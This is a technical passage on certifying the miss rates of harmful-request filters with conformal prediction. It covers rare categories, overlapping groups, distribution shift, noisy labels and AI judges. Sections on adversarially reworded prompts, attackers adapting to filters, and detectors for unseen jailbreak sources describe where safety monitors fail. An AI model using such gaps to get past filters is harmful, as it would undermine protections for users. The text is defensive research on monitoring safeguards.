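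Reporting only "refuse" hides this difference, so it is better to publish the counts and the upper limit too. The limits in the table all hold simultaneously with 95% confidence, regardless of the target. The operator can therefore certify that the miss rate for weapons is at most 10.9%, although this is a weak claim.

Trying to guarantee coverage for more categories at once makes each guarantee harder to certify. The face-photo researchers tried to guarantee 90% coverage for all 14 criteria at once, which required at least 139 calibration violations per criterion. Even the criterion with the most violations had a median of 114, so the system asked for a new photo every time.

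## Can a guarantee cover overlapping categories, or ones nobody has named?

A single request can be an attempt at fraud, written in Bangla, late in a long conversation. An operator might want to bound the miss rate for fraud, for Bangla and for long conversations, but a method that puts each request in only one of these categories can't do all three. The operator could treat every combination as its own category, but twelve AILuminate hazards, ten languages and three conversation lengths make 360 combinations. A 5% target then requires at least 6,840 calibration prompts, 19 for each combination, and some combinations will hardly ever occur.

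*Conformal Classification with Equalized Coverage for Adaptively Selected Groups* (2024) shows how much calibrating for every group can enlarge prediction sets. In one test, sets could contain up to six labels. With a sample of 2,000, exhaustive calibration for every group produced sets averaging 5.1 labels in one region, compared with 1.5 for a pooled cut-off. The paper's own method, which uses the data to choose which groups to protect, averaged 1.6.

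### One threshold built from several groups

Gibbs, Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Conformal Prediction with Conditional Guarantees*, avoid the combinations by rewriting the per-request guarantee. Let M be 1 if the filter misses a harmful request X and 0 if it catches it. A miss rate of exactly α at every request is equivalent to

E[f(X) × (M − α)] = 0 for every function f.

Each f weights requests differently. If f is 1 for every request, the equation means that the overall miss rate is α. If f is 1 for requests in Bangla and 0 for all others, it means that the miss rate on Bangla requests is α. No useful method can satisfy the equation for every f, so Gibbs and colleagues choose a limited family of functions and guarantee the equation only for those.

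When the family consists of groups, the threshold for a request is a sum of adjustments, one for each group it belongs to. The threshold might be 0.60 for most requests, 0.20 lower for Bangla and 0.15 lower for long conversations, which makes it 0.25 for a long conversation in Bangla. The method finds these numbers by quantile regression, a way of fitting a quantile that varies with the input:

1. Provisionally treat the new request as harmful, and add its score to the n calibration scores.
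2. Choose the adjustments that minimize the total penalty. A prompt that scores below its threshold adds (1 − α) times the distance to the penalty, and a prompt that scores above it adds α times the distance.
3. Block the new request if its score is at least its own threshold.

With a 5% target, a miss pulls the threshold down 19 times as hard as a catch pushes it up. Changing the adjustment for Bangla moves the thresholds of all Bangla prompts and no others. At the minimum, the pulls and pushes balance, so there is one miss for every 19 catches among the Bangla prompts. The same holds for long conversations, however many prompts belong to both groups. (A few prompts will lie exactly on their thresholds. The filter blocks them, which can only reduce misses.) Since the fit treats the new request just like the calibration prompts, the new request is no more likely to be a miss than they are.

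Plain quantile regression loses this protection because it leaves the new request out of the fit. In simulations by Gibbs and colleagues, it fell noticeably short of its target when there was one adjustment for every 10 or 20 calibration examples. Including the new request means updating the fit for every request, but an efficient algorithm does this with much less computation than running a full regression each time.

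For every listed group G, the miss rate is at most α. If the scores have a continuous distribution, it is also at least

α − (number of groups) / ((n + 1) × p_G),

where p_G is now the group's share of harmful requests. The subtracted term is roughly the number of groups divided by the number of calibration prompts in G, and it limits how overcautious the filter can be. With 25 groups and 10,000 prompts, it is about 1.25 percentage points for a group with a 20% share. For a group with a 1% share it is 25 points, so with a 5% target the theory doesn't exclude a filter that blocks everything in that group. A randomized version hits the target exactly, but it is as vulnerable to resent requests as a filter that breaks ties at random.

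Longer lists also have a practical drawback. When Gibbs and colleagues added features unrelated to the outcome, the prediction sets grew and the worst coverage gap widened.

The guarantee covers only the groups on the list, and it doesn't cover their intersections unless those are listed too. Suppose harmful requests are split equally among long and short conversations in English and Bangla. If the filter misses 10% of long conversations in Bangla, 10% of short ones in English and nothing else, the miss rate is 5% for each language and each length. *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (2017) named this pattern in research on discrimination, where a classifier can look fair by race and by sex but treat one combination of the two badly. An operator who worries about long conversations in Bangla has to list them as a separate group, which is still much less work than listing all 360 combinations.

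*Shape-Adaptive Conditional Calibration for Conformal Prediction via Minimax Optimization* (2026) tested the method on four overlapping groups in simulated data. Coverage was accurate in each group, and less accurate with a pooled cut-off. But the test used a separate term for each combination of groups, so it gives little evidence of how well a short list of overlapping groups performs.

A simpler alternative, from Barber and colleagues, applies the lowest threshold among the groups a request belongs to. *Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control* (Aldirawi and Guo, 2026) compares this approach with calibrating the combined rule directly. Both are valid, and direct calibration can give smaller prediction sets, but neither is always better.

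### A test on language-model answers

*Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods* (Cherian, Gibbs and Candès, 2024) uses the weighted-average method to remove false claims from a language model's answers. The system splits an answer into claims, scores each one, and deletes those that score below a threshold, which can depend on features of the question and answer.

In one experiment, a system filtered claims out of GPT-3.5-Turbo's answers to medical questions from four public datasets. The goal was a 90% chance that the remaining text contained no unsupported claims. Each of 100 random splits used 2,354 answers for calibration and 500 for testing. With an existing confidence score, the system kept only 24% of claims on average. Training a combination of scores raised this to 39%.

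Cherian and colleagues then let the promised probability vary between answers so that most answers would keep at least 70% of their claims. The promised probabilities fell to between 50% and 85% and closely matched how often the answers were free of unsupported claims. For a question about shingles vaccines, lowering the probability from 90% to 63% preserved nearly the whole answer. A harmful-request filter could relax its target for difficult requests in the same way and block fewer harmless ones, but it would then be weakest on the requests that are hardest to classify.

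The other experiment is closer to the problem of rare categories. Cherian and colleagues had the model write biographies of 8,516 people with Wikipedia pages, and allowed up to three false claims in each. They grouped the people by their page views in January 2023. The group with fewer than 100 views made up 1.5% of the data, or about 88 of the 5,890 calibration examples.

With a pooled threshold, the error rate varied with the page's popularity. The new method kept it close to the target in every group by deleting more claims about obscure people and fewer about famous ones. These groups don't overlap, so separate thresholds could have provided the same guarantee. Language models judged which claims were true, so the error rates in both experiments are only as reliable as those judgments.

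### Groups that depend on the label

The method of Gibbs and colleagues works for groups that software can identify from the request, such as its language or length. Fraud is not such a group, because a new request has not been labelled yet when the filter has to decide. *Kandinsky Conformal Prediction* (Bairaktari, Wu and Wu, 2025) removes this restriction by letting groups depend on both the input and the label. Groups can overlap, so one list can include "fraud", "Bangla" and "fraud in Bangla".

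A filter would test each harm category in turn, as it does with separate tests for disjoint categories. But the threshold for fraud, for example, is now the sum of the adjustments for all the groups the request would belong to if it were fraud. The adjustment for Bangla applies only to requests in Bangla, so a classifier's poor performance in that language doesn't lower the threshold for requests in other languages.

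The main version fits the adjustments once, on the calibration data alone, and uses them for all later requests. With probability at least 1 − δ over the calibration data, the miss rate in each group G differs from α by at most

(1/p_G) × [C√(K/n) + K/n + max(α, 1 − α)√(2 ln(4/δ)/n)],

where K is the number of groups and C is a constant that the theorem doesn't specify. Once n is much larger than K, doubling the number of groups increases the first term by about 41%, and halving the error takes four times as many examples. Bairaktari and colleagues show that no method can improve on this rate in general.

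However, the bound is nearly useless as a certificate at realistic sample sizes. With a 5% target and a 5% failure probability, the last term alone is 28 percentage points for a group with a 10% share and 10,000 prompts. Reducing it to one point would take about 7.9 million prompts. An operator would do better to fit the thresholds this way and then test them on fresh prompts with the binomial formula, which needs 59 prompts per group with no misses to certify a miss rate of at most 5%. Overlap reduces the total number of prompts needed, because a fraud prompt in Bangla counts towards both groups.

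Another version, used by Gibbs and colleagues, includes the new request in the fit. Its average error is at most K/((n + 1)p_G), which shrinks much faster as n grows. However, it requires new calculations for every request, and the bound holds only on average over calibration sets.

Bairaktari and colleagues tested the main version on toxic comments, the closest published case to a harmful-request filter. They used CivilComments with 16 overlapping groups, each combining one of eight demographic attributes with a label of toxic or non-toxic. The conformal step didn't receive a new comment's demographic attributes. A separate model used the toxicity classifier's output and each possible label to estimate the probability that the comment belonged to each group. The theory allows these probabilities in place of definite group membership, but assumes they are exactly right.

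The Kandinsky method had the smallest average gap between actual and target coverage when groups averaged more than 500 calibration comments. Calibrating separately for toxic and non-toxic comments did better when groups averaged 250. Coverage was most accurate in groups with more than 2,000 comments, which is far more than most operators will have for weapons requests. In a separate test on predicting incomes in up to 31 American states, the difference in coverage between the best- and worst-covered states grew with the number of states for every method.

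### Protecting groups that nobody has named

An operator can't list a kind of request that nobody has thought of, but can try to target features that such requests are likely to share. Kaur, Jordan and Alaa (2025), in *Conformal Prediction Sets with Improved Conditional Coverage using Trust Scores*, found that image classifiers with a pooled cut-off had their worst coverage where they were confident and wrong. Whether a new prediction is wrong isn't known when it is made, so their method uses a trust score as a clue. The score is the distance from the new example to the nearest training example of any other class, divided by the distance to the nearest one of the predicted class. A low score means the example resembles some other class more than the predicted one.

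The method then applies the regression of Gibbs and colleagues, with a cut-off that depends on the classifier's confidence and the trust score. The table shows results at a 90% target. The gap is the average distance from the target, in percentage points, across bins of images with similar confidence and trust scores. "LT" marks versions of the datasets in which some classes are much rarer than others.

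| Dataset | Gap, pooled cut-off | Gap, trust scores | Labels per set, pooled cut-off | Labels per set, trust scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 6.4 | 4.4 | 4.3 | 22.4 |
| ImageNet-LT | 4.5 | 2.2 | 50.4 | 58.6 |
| Places365 | 5.8 | 4.4 | 14.2 | 16.0 |
| Places365-LT | 5.6 | 1.7 | 43.5 | 37.1 |

On ImageNet the sets were five times as large, though the paper describes them as not significantly larger. The gaps were much wider when examples were grouped by where the true label ranked among the classifier's guesses, which measures confident errors more directly. On ImageNet, that gap fell from 33.1 to 23.7 points. On photographs of skin conditions, coverage for the worst-covered skin type rose from 86% to 87%, a difference within the range of error.

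The formal guarantee is weaker than the paper states. The paper claims coverage for every combination of a confidence range and a trust range, but its regression has a separate term for each range rather than one for each combination, so the gerrymandering example applies. The experiments use smooth curves instead of ranges, and the theory guarantees only certain weighted averages for those curves.

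A filter could use the same idea to lower its threshold for requests it scores as harmless but that resemble harmful training prompts. This might catch fraud requests with unusual wording. It would probably do little to catch a weapons request that looks like chemistry homework, since the most similar training prompts would be harmless.

Lee and Ren (2025), in *Conditional predictive inference with L^k-coverage control*, instead limit how large the failures can be, wherever they occur. Their method picks a random point and calculates the miss rate around it, with more weight on nearby requests. Call this local miss rate m. An ordinary guarantee bounds the average of m over all points. Lee and Ren bound the average of a power of m:

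E[m^k] ≤ α^k.

A higher power k penalizes large local miss rates more heavily. The recommended value is k = 2, since higher powers need far more data. Calibration draws pairs of examples for each random point and counts how often the filter misses both, because the probability of two misses is the square of the probability of one. The guarantee is exact for finite samples and holds for any distribution, apart from a scaling factor that the method estimates from training data.

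The probability of a local miss rate of ε or more is therefore at most (α/ε)^k. With a 5% target, an ordinary average guarantee would allow the filter to miss everything in up to 5% of neighborhoods. That share falls to 0.25% with k = 2 and to 0.0125% with k = 3. A rare kind of request could still fall within the remaining 0.25%, or be hidden inside a larger neighborhood of requests that the filter catches easily.

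Another drawback for a filter is that the method produces a single cut-off for all requests, so if the scores are poor in one region, it has to be stricter everywhere. In a simulation where a fifth of the inputs were much noisier than the rest, it widened all the prediction intervals to cover those inputs. With a score that already accounted for the noise, its intervals were about as wide as those from ordinary conformal prediction.

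### Searching for failing groups

An operator can also look for failing groups in labelled data, name them and add them to the list. According to *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, getting enough data is not a serious obstacle if the family of possible groups has a limited VC dimension. Computation is a greater obstacle. *Distribution-Specific Auditing For Subgroup Fairness* (2024) explains that finding a disadvantaged subgroup among exponentially many is equivalent to agnostic learning, the problem of finding the best-fitting rule when no rule fits perfectly. Researchers believe no efficient algorithm can do this in general except for the simplest families. The paper efficiently solves a variant of the problem, but proves strong limits on extending that solution to richer families.

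Any search will also find groups that look bad by chance. Suppose a filter misses exactly 5% of every kind of harmful request, and an analyst checks 200 separate groups of 40 prompts each. There is about a 94% chance that at least one group will have six or more misses, which is a measured miss rate of at least 15%.

Reusing the same prompts to fix the problem can be more dangerous than a false alarm. An analyst could define a narrow new group that contains every prompt the filter missed. The remaining prompts would then show no misses, and the analyst could certify them with the binomial formula, although new requests of the same kinds would still get through. The rank argument and the binomial formula both require the groups to be fixed before anyone sees the results. Gibbs and colleagues acknowledge that adjusting their method after looking at coverage falls outside their theory, though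 they expect small adjustments to be harmless.

The safe procedure is to search for groups in one part of the labelled data and certify them on another, using fresh prompts from each newly found group.

*Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing* (Cherian and Candès, 2023) presents an alternative method that bounds the error in every group of a collection at once, even an infinite collection, without a second sample. It uses the bootstrap, which repeatedly resamples the data to estimate how much the results would vary by chance. Because the bounds hold simultaneously, an analyst can pick out the worst group afterwards and still trust its bound. However, the collection has to be fixed in advance, and covering more groups generally makes the bounds wider.

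### Certificates that do not rest on sampling

All these guarantees concern how often a filter misses requests drawn from some population. Formal verification instead aims to prove that a classifier never fails in a given region, however rarely requests fall there. Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026) applied it in *Beyond Red-Teaming* to three toxicity classifiers they had trained from BERT, GPT-2 and Llama 3.1 8B.

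Each classifier turns a prompt into a long list of numbers, its internal representation, and calculates the harm score from a weighted sum of them. Kezins and colleagues took the representations of 10,000 toxic texts from ToxiGen and drew boxes around them. The lowest score in a box is at the corner where every number with a positive weight is at its smallest and every number with a negative weight is at its largest. If that score is above the threshold, so is every other score in the box.

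No classifier passed, because the toxic region always contained a point that the classifier would allow, whether the region was one large box or several smaller ones and whichever of two thresholds was used. An ordinary test would have found these safety holes, although the paper presents the result as proof of holes that testing alone can't reveal. Some of the toxic texts used to draw the boxes scored between 0.002 and 0.070, far below every threshold used, and a box can't pass if it contains a text the classifier missed.

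Kezins and colleagues also fitted bell-shaped distributions to the toxic representations and calculated what fraction of each distribution lay above the threshold. The measured figures in the table come from 100 other toxic texts. These texts were also used to choose the thresholds, so the measured figures may be too optimistic.

| Classifier | Modelled fraction above threshold | Toxic texts caught in the test |
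|---|---|---|
| BERT | 55% | 86% |
| GPT-2 | 90% | 85% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 80% | 100% |

The differences show that the modelled fractions are not reliable estimates of the catch rate. Lowering BERT's threshold raised its modelled fraction to 100%, but BERT then blocked 59 of 100 harmless texts.

The regions also represent toxic requests poorly. Many points in a box may not correspond to any possible text, and Kezins and colleagues can't convert a failing point back into a prompt. The proof covers only the classifier's final step, and it provides no certificate for kinds of harm missing from the original texts. For Llama, the single box contained only 23% of the toxic texts held back to test it.

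If a box for weapons requests did pass, the filter would catch every request inside it, including phrasings nobody had tried. The operator would still need to know what fraction of real weapons requests fall inside the box. Estimating that fraction requires a fresh sample of weapons requests, and the same sample could measure the filter's miss rate directly.

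## Does the guarantee survive changing requests and wrong labels?

Certificates based on calibration prompts assume that new requests come from the same distribution as those prompts and that the labels are correct. Requests change and labels are sometimes wrong, but how much this weakens the guarantee depends on the kind of change or error.

### When only the mix of categories changes

Suppose weapons requests become more common and fraud becomes rarer, but the requests within each category stay the same. Statisticians call this label shift. The miss rate m_k for category k depends only on how that category's requests score and on the filter's thresholds. Neither has changed, so every category guarantee still holds. If q_k is the new share of category k and each category has a target of α, the overall miss rate is

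q₁m₁ + q₂m₂ + … + q_K m_K ≤ (q₁ + q₂ + … + q_K)α = α.

A pooled guarantee bounds only the average with the old shares, and the average with the new shares can be higher. In the running example, the overall miss rate is 3.45% when weapons requests are 1% of harmful requests. If their share grows to 5% and the share of fraud falls from 70% to 66%, the overall miss rate becomes

0.66 × 2% + 0.20 × 4% + 0.09 × 5% + 0.05 × 80% = 6.57%.

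This exceeds the 5% target, although neither the filter nor the requests within any category have changed. A rise in the weapons share to 3% would be enough to push the overall rate just above 5%. If each category has its own 5% guarantee, no change in the mix can push the overall rate above 5%. Han, Qu and colleagues confirmed this in a controlled test that changed only the class shares (*The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift*, 2026). Their thresholds, calibrated separately for each class, kept coverage close to its target in every class.

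This protection doesn't cover a changing mix inside a category. If more fraud requests are of a kind that the classifier scores low, the fraud miss rate can rise even when the shares of all four categories stay the same. The protection also doesn't cover the false-block rate, which depends on harmless traffic. For example, a filter that confuses chemistry homework with weapons requests would block a larger share of harmless requests in exam season.

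### When the requests within a category change

The distance between distributions in Kraft's theorem, known as the total variation distance, also measures the size of a change from P to Q:

TV(P, Q) = the largest value of |P(A) − Q(A)| over all events A.

For a fixed threshold, one such event is that a request scores below the threshold. If requests in category k change from distribution P_k to Q_k, the probability of this event rises by at most TV(P_k, Q_k). Averaging over calibration sets gives

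P(miss) ≤ α_k + TV(P_k, Q_k).

If a new kind of request replaces a tenth of fraud requests, the distance is at most 0.1, so a 5% bound on the miss rate becomes 15%. This is close to the true worst case, since a filter that misses 5% of the old kinds and all of the new kind misses 14.5% overall.

*Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2022) proves a more general bound that allows every calibration example to have its own distribution. It also shows that the bound can use the distance between the scores instead of the distance between the data. The distance between the scores is usually much smaller, because a score is a single number and a prompt has many features. For example, if people start writing fraud requests in a tone that doesn't affect the classifier's scores, the miss rate stays the same.

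Operators rarely know either distance. According to *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025), estimating the total variation distance is impractical without the two probability densities. Comparing old and new fraud scores requires a labelled sample of new fraud requests, and an operator who has that sample can measure the miss rate directly.

Unlabelled traffic is much easier to get, but Han and colleagues prove that it can't solve the problem in general. Suppose requests that score around 0.3 become more common. They could be homework questions or weapons requests in new wording, and the unlabelled traffic would look the same in both cases. To keep its weapons guarantee in either case, a filter must block most of them, which has no benefit if they are homework questions. Neither more unlabelled data nor a cleverer or randomized method helps.

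The result doesn't apply if the operator can assume some link between the old data and the new. In *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019) assume that the inputs change but the probability of each label for a given input stays the same. This is fairly plausible for prompts under a fixed policy. Their method weights each calibration example by how much more common inputs like it have become, a ratio that unlabelled data can help to estimate. They tested it on noise measurements from aircraft wing sections, with a 90% coverage target. After they deliberately changed the mix of inputs, ordinary conformal prediction covered 82.2% of cases, and the weighted version, which used the true ratios, covered 90.8%.

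For a filter, the main obstacle is that the calibration set has to contain every kind of request that occurs after the change. Weights can't make up for wording that it lacks entirely. Weighting also reduces the effective number of examples, which a common rule of thumb puts at

(w₁ + … + w_n)² / (w₁² + … + w_n²).

If 10 of 100 weapons prompts use coded language and each of those 10 gets ten times the weight of each remaining prompt, the effective sample size is about 33.

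### A test on reworded prompts

In *Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback*, Skalse, Pona and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct conformal test on harmful prompts. They used WildGuardMix, a dataset of plain and adversarially reworded prompts, and sorted the prompts into 14 classes, one for harmless prompts and 13 for different risks. They trained DistilBERT, a small language model, on 10,719 plain prompts and no reworded ones. Its accuracy was 78.5% on plain test prompts and 59.1% on reworded ones. On both together, its accuracy was 69.1%, but its F1 score averaged only 0.39 over the 14 classes, so it probably did badly on several of the smaller classes.

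Their conformal method is for a monitor that either handles a prompt itself or passes it to a person, and learns the true label only if it passes the prompt on. It works as follows:

1. With a small fixed probability, the monitor asks for the prompt's label and makes no prediction.
2. Otherwise, it picks a threshold at random from a fixed list, favoring those that would have done well on the labelled prompts so far.
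3. It outputs every class whose probability is within that threshold of the most likely class's probability.

The method never learns whether its own predictions were right, but it does need some labels. In this test, it asked for about 5% of them. For T prompts and a list of J thresholds, it guarantees

expected coverage ≥ β − (2√(ln J) + 1) / T^(1/3),

where the operator chooses β. (Prompts that the monitor passes on count as not covered.) The guarantee doesn't require exchangeability. It holds even if an opponent who knows the classifier and the method chooses the prompts, provided that the opponent chooses them all in advance. It doesn't cover people who see a request blocked and change the next one.

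The guarantee is weak for streams of this length. With the 6,404 reworded prompts and six thresholds, the subtracted term is 19.8 percentage points, so even setting β to 100% guarantees only about 80% coverage. Reducing the term to one percentage point would take about 50 million prompts. Measured coverage was higher than the guarantee, but the prediction sets were often vague. With β at 75% and 64 thresholds, coverage of the reworded prompts was 72.1%, and the sets averaged 3.0 labels.

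Skalse and colleagues report coverage only for the whole stream, not by risk category. The guarantee is also an average over the stream, including harmless prompts, so it can hold even if the monitor misses every weapons request. Applying the method to one category wouldn't solve this, because with 100 weapons requests and six thresholds, the subtracted term is 79 points. In a million requests with the running example's shares, the method would collect about 10,000 labels, and only about one would be for a weapons request.

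### Noticing unfamiliar attacks

People who want a harmful answer can change their requests in response to the filter. Their new requests depend on what the filter blocked before, so they are no longer exchangeable with the calibration prompts. *Strategic Conformal Prediction* (2024) studies people who alter their inputs in response to a model, and most of its results also depend on the total variation distance. An operator can't predict the effect of a stricter threshold just by testing it on old requests, because the new threshold may change what people send.

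An operator can at least watch for signs of such a change. In *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources*, Qian, Cui and colleagues (2026) test whether a stream of attack prompts still comes from a known source, meaning a particular attack method used against a particular model. For each known source, they calculate a conformal p-value for every new prompt, as the phishing filter did for emails. The p-value is based on how unusual the target model's internal representation of the prompt is for that source, and a low value is evidence that the prompt came from a different source.

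The test raises an alarm only if it rejects every known source. If rejecting one source were enough, it would raise an alarm whenever attackers used any known source, because prompts from one source look unusual compared with the others. One version, Persist-3, averages the evidence over the last ten prompts and requires the average to stay above a threshold for three steps in a row. The other, SR-DKW, accumulates evidence over the whole stream.

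Qian and colleagues held out each of eleven attack methods in turn and switched to it halfway through streams of 1,000 prompts. Persist-3 detected the switch in 45.8% of streams (95% interval 34% to 63%) and SR-DKW in 64.8% (49% to 79%). Neither raised a false alarm in 1,835 streams from a single known source. When attackers switched between known sources, Persist-3 raised false alarms in 0.6% of streams and SR-DKW in 0.3%. New sources that resembled a known one were the hardest to detect.

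An alarm means that a certificate may have lapsed, because the calibration prompts may no longer represent current attacks. It doesn't measure the new miss rate or identify the harm categories affected. The absence of an alarm is weak evidence that the certificate still holds, since the detectors missed between a third and just over half of the new sources. Each test stream contained only attacks from a single source. In real traffic, an operator would first have to separate the attacks, including those the filter had let through, from harmless requests.

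The alarm can still help defend against attacks. In a replay of recorded attacks against one existing guardrail, sending every prompt that followed an alarm to stricter review raised the share of successful attacks intercepted from 39.7% to 47.1% with Persist-3 and 49.7% with SR-DKW. This assumes the review stops every attack it receives.

### Recalibrating with fresh labels

If requests within a category may have changed in an unknown way, the operator needs new labelled prompts from that category. Han and colleagues give a procedure for this that works almost like issuing twelve separate certificates. It divides the failure probability by an extra factor of two, so it needs slightly more prompts. With an overall failure probability of 5%, it needs at least 121 new prompts per category for a 5% target and 615 for a 1% target, compared with 107 and 546 for separate certificates. Han and colleagues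 also prove that halving the error in the thresholds takes about four times as many labels.

Collecting this many weapons prompts after every change may be impossible. Barber, Candès and colleagues propose keeping old examples but gradually giving them less weight, for instance by multiplying each weight by 0.99 whenever a new example arrives. On Australian electricity data, the coverage of ordinary conformal prediction fell far below its 90% target for a long period, while the weighted version stayed near the target. The guarantee still holds with these weights if the data turn out to be exchangeable.

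Giving older examples less weight limits how strict the target can be. With a decay factor of 0.99 per example, the weights can't add up to more than 99, so the lowest possible target is about 1% no matter how many examples arrive. A rare category also adapts slowly. If the operator gets one labelled weapons prompt a week, a prompt from a year ago still has 59% of its original weight. A smaller factor would adapt faster but couldn't support a 1% target.

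### How wrong labels bias a certificate

Suppose a fraction c of the prompts labelled "weapons" don't belong there, and a fraction r of these score below the weapons threshold. If the filter's true miss rate for weapons is m, the calibration set shows a miss rate of (1 − c)m + cr. Calibration sets this figure to the target α, so the true miss rate is about

m = (α − cr) / (1 − c).

If the wrongly labelled prompts are fraud and score high, r is close to zero and the true miss rate is above the target. If they are harmless and score low, r is close to one, the true miss rate is below the target, and the filter blocks more harmless requests than necessary. For example, with a 5% target, if 4% of the calibration set is harmless prompts that all score below the threshold, the true miss rate is 1.0%.

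Labeling errors between categories affect rare categories most. In a set of 10,000 harmful prompts with the running example's shares, 7,000 are fraud and 100 are weapons. If annotators label 1% of the fraud prompts as weapons, the weapons set contains 170 prompts, of which 41% are fraud. If those 70 fraud prompts all score above the threshold, a 5% target produces a true miss rate of 8.5% for weapons. Mislabeling 1% of the weapons prompts as fraud would add only one prompt to the thousands in the fraud set.

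Small calibration sets are also more sensitive to single labeling errors. With 19 prompts and a 5% target, the lowest score sets the threshold, so one harmless prompt mislabeled as harmful, with a score of 0.01, would make the filter block nearly everything. With 999 prompts, the same error would shift the threshold by about one rank.

*Adaptive conformal classification with noisy labels* (Sesia, Wang and Tong, 2023) derives the bias for any number of classes and proves that ordinary calibration still achieves at least the promised coverage under two conditions. The label errors must depend only on the true label, and the model must tend to give examples of each class a better score for that class than it gives examples of other classes. A filter with a dedicated weapons score could satisfy the second condition, but a filter with one shared harm score doesn't if fraud scores higher than weapons,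 as in the running example.

Label errors in harm categories probably depend on the input, so *Label Noise Robustness of Conformal Prediction* (2022) is too reassuring when it argues that people should generally feel safe using conformal prediction with noisy labels unless the noise is adversarial. For example, an annotator who doesn't understand coded language may label a weapons request harmless, and the classifier may give it a low score for the same reason. If this happens to a tenth of weapons requests and the filter misses all of those, a 5% miss rate in the calibration set means a true miss rate of 14.5%.

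Sesia and colleagues have a method for correcting the thresholds if the operator knows how often each label gets confused with each other label. *When Does Trimming Help Conformal Prediction?* (2026) tested a correction of this kind on Californian census data with artificially corrupted labels. The correction raised coverage of the worst-covered class at all three noise levels.

The correction includes a safety margin that depends on the size of the smallest class. With two classes and a tenth of each class's labels wrong, the margin is about 3.6 percentage points for 1,000 examples per class and about 11 points for 100, which is more than twice a 5% target. The correction also assumes that label errors don't depend on the input, as does the method in *Conformal Prediction of Classifiers with Many Classes based on Noisy Labels* (2025). Neither method would correct for weapons requests that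 annotators overlook because of their wording.

### Certifying with an imperfect AI judge

An operator can have a language model label far more requests than people could, but its errors would bias the certificate too. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, correct for this with a small set that people have labelled. On that set, they estimate the judge's true positive rate (TPR), the fraction of real failures it flags, and its false positive rate (FPR), the fraction of acceptable cases it flags. If the true failure rate were α, the judge would flag a fraction

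α′ = FPR + (TPR − FPR)α.

With a 5% limit, a TPR of 95% and an FPR of 1%, α′ is 5.7%. The system passes if the judge flags less than 5.7% of a large sample by a sufficient margin. This margin allows for sampling error in both the judged sample and the human-labelled set, so it is larger when the human-labelled set is small.

The judge doesn't always help. Feng and colleagues derive when their test is more likely to certify a good system than one that uses only the human labels. For a 5% limit, a true failure rate of 2% and a TPR of 95%, the judge helps if its FPR is 1% but not if it is 2%. For a 1% limit and a true failure rate of 0.5%, the FPR has to be below about 0.36%. In experiments on toxic comments, hate speech and chatbot safety, the method did much better than human labels alone when the judge was good. Prediction-powered inference, an existing technique, usually did better still,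 but it reveals less about the judge's errors.

The paper describes its error control as guaranteed for finite samples, but its theorem allows the failure probability to exceed the chosen level by an amount that shrinks as the samples grow. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that their approximations may be poor when the human-labelled set is very small or failures are rare, which is usual for a rare category. If 2% of cases are failures, 100 human-labelled cases contain only about two failures from which to estimate the TPR.

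If applied to requests that a filter has allowed, the method would bound the share that are harmful, not the miss rate. It would also be useless for weapons requests in ordinary traffic. At a 5% miss rate, a million requests in the running example include five missed weapons requests, while even a judge with a false positive rate of 0.1% would wrongly flag about 1,000 others.

### When annotators disagree

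Some labels have no clear right answer. A certificate then depends on the rule that turns several opinions into one label, as in this invented example:

| A prompt counts as harmful if | Harmful prompts | Missed | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All annotators say so | 300 | 3 | 1.0% |
| A majority says so | 360 | 21 | 5.8% |
| At least a third say so | 420 | 51 | 12.1% |

The filter is the same in each row, so a miss rate is hard to interpret unless the operator also publishes the labelling rule. Majority votes are unreliable for contested prompts. If 60% of possible annotators would call a prompt harmful, a panel of three has a 35% chance of labelling it harmless, and a panel of 15 still has a 21% chance. In *A Collaborative Content Moderation Framework for Toxicity Detection*, Villate-Castillo, Del Ser and Sanz (2024) cite advice to use at least 12 to 15 annotators per item, and warn that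 some disagreement comes from careless work or missing information instead of real differences of opinion.

Their own system trains one model to predict both whether a comment is toxic and how much annotators would disagree about it, then applies conformal prediction to both outputs. Moderators set the level of predicted disagreement at which a comment goes to a human reviewer.

*Two Uncertainties Are Not One* (Yadav, 2026) tested whether a classifier's own confidence identifies contested cases, using 142,658 comments with contested ones deliberately overrepresented. The confidence of a cheap commercial moderation model had almost no correlation with annotator disagreement (−0.04). Asking the model about six specific attributes, such as threats and insults, and measuring how undecided its answers were worked better. This measure ranked a highly contested comment above a less contested one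 75% of the time, compared with 46% for ordinary confidence. But ordinary confidence was better at picking out comments where an automatic decision was likely to have bad consequences, so which comments to send for review depends on the purpose of the review.

In the same study, several guard models, including WildGuard and Llama Guard 3, ranked toxic comments above non-toxic ones only 57% to 72% of the time. Yadav attributes this to developers tuning these models to catch clear violations rather than to rank borderline comments. An operator could leave contested prompts out of the calibration set, but the certificate would then cover only requests that annotators agree are harmful.
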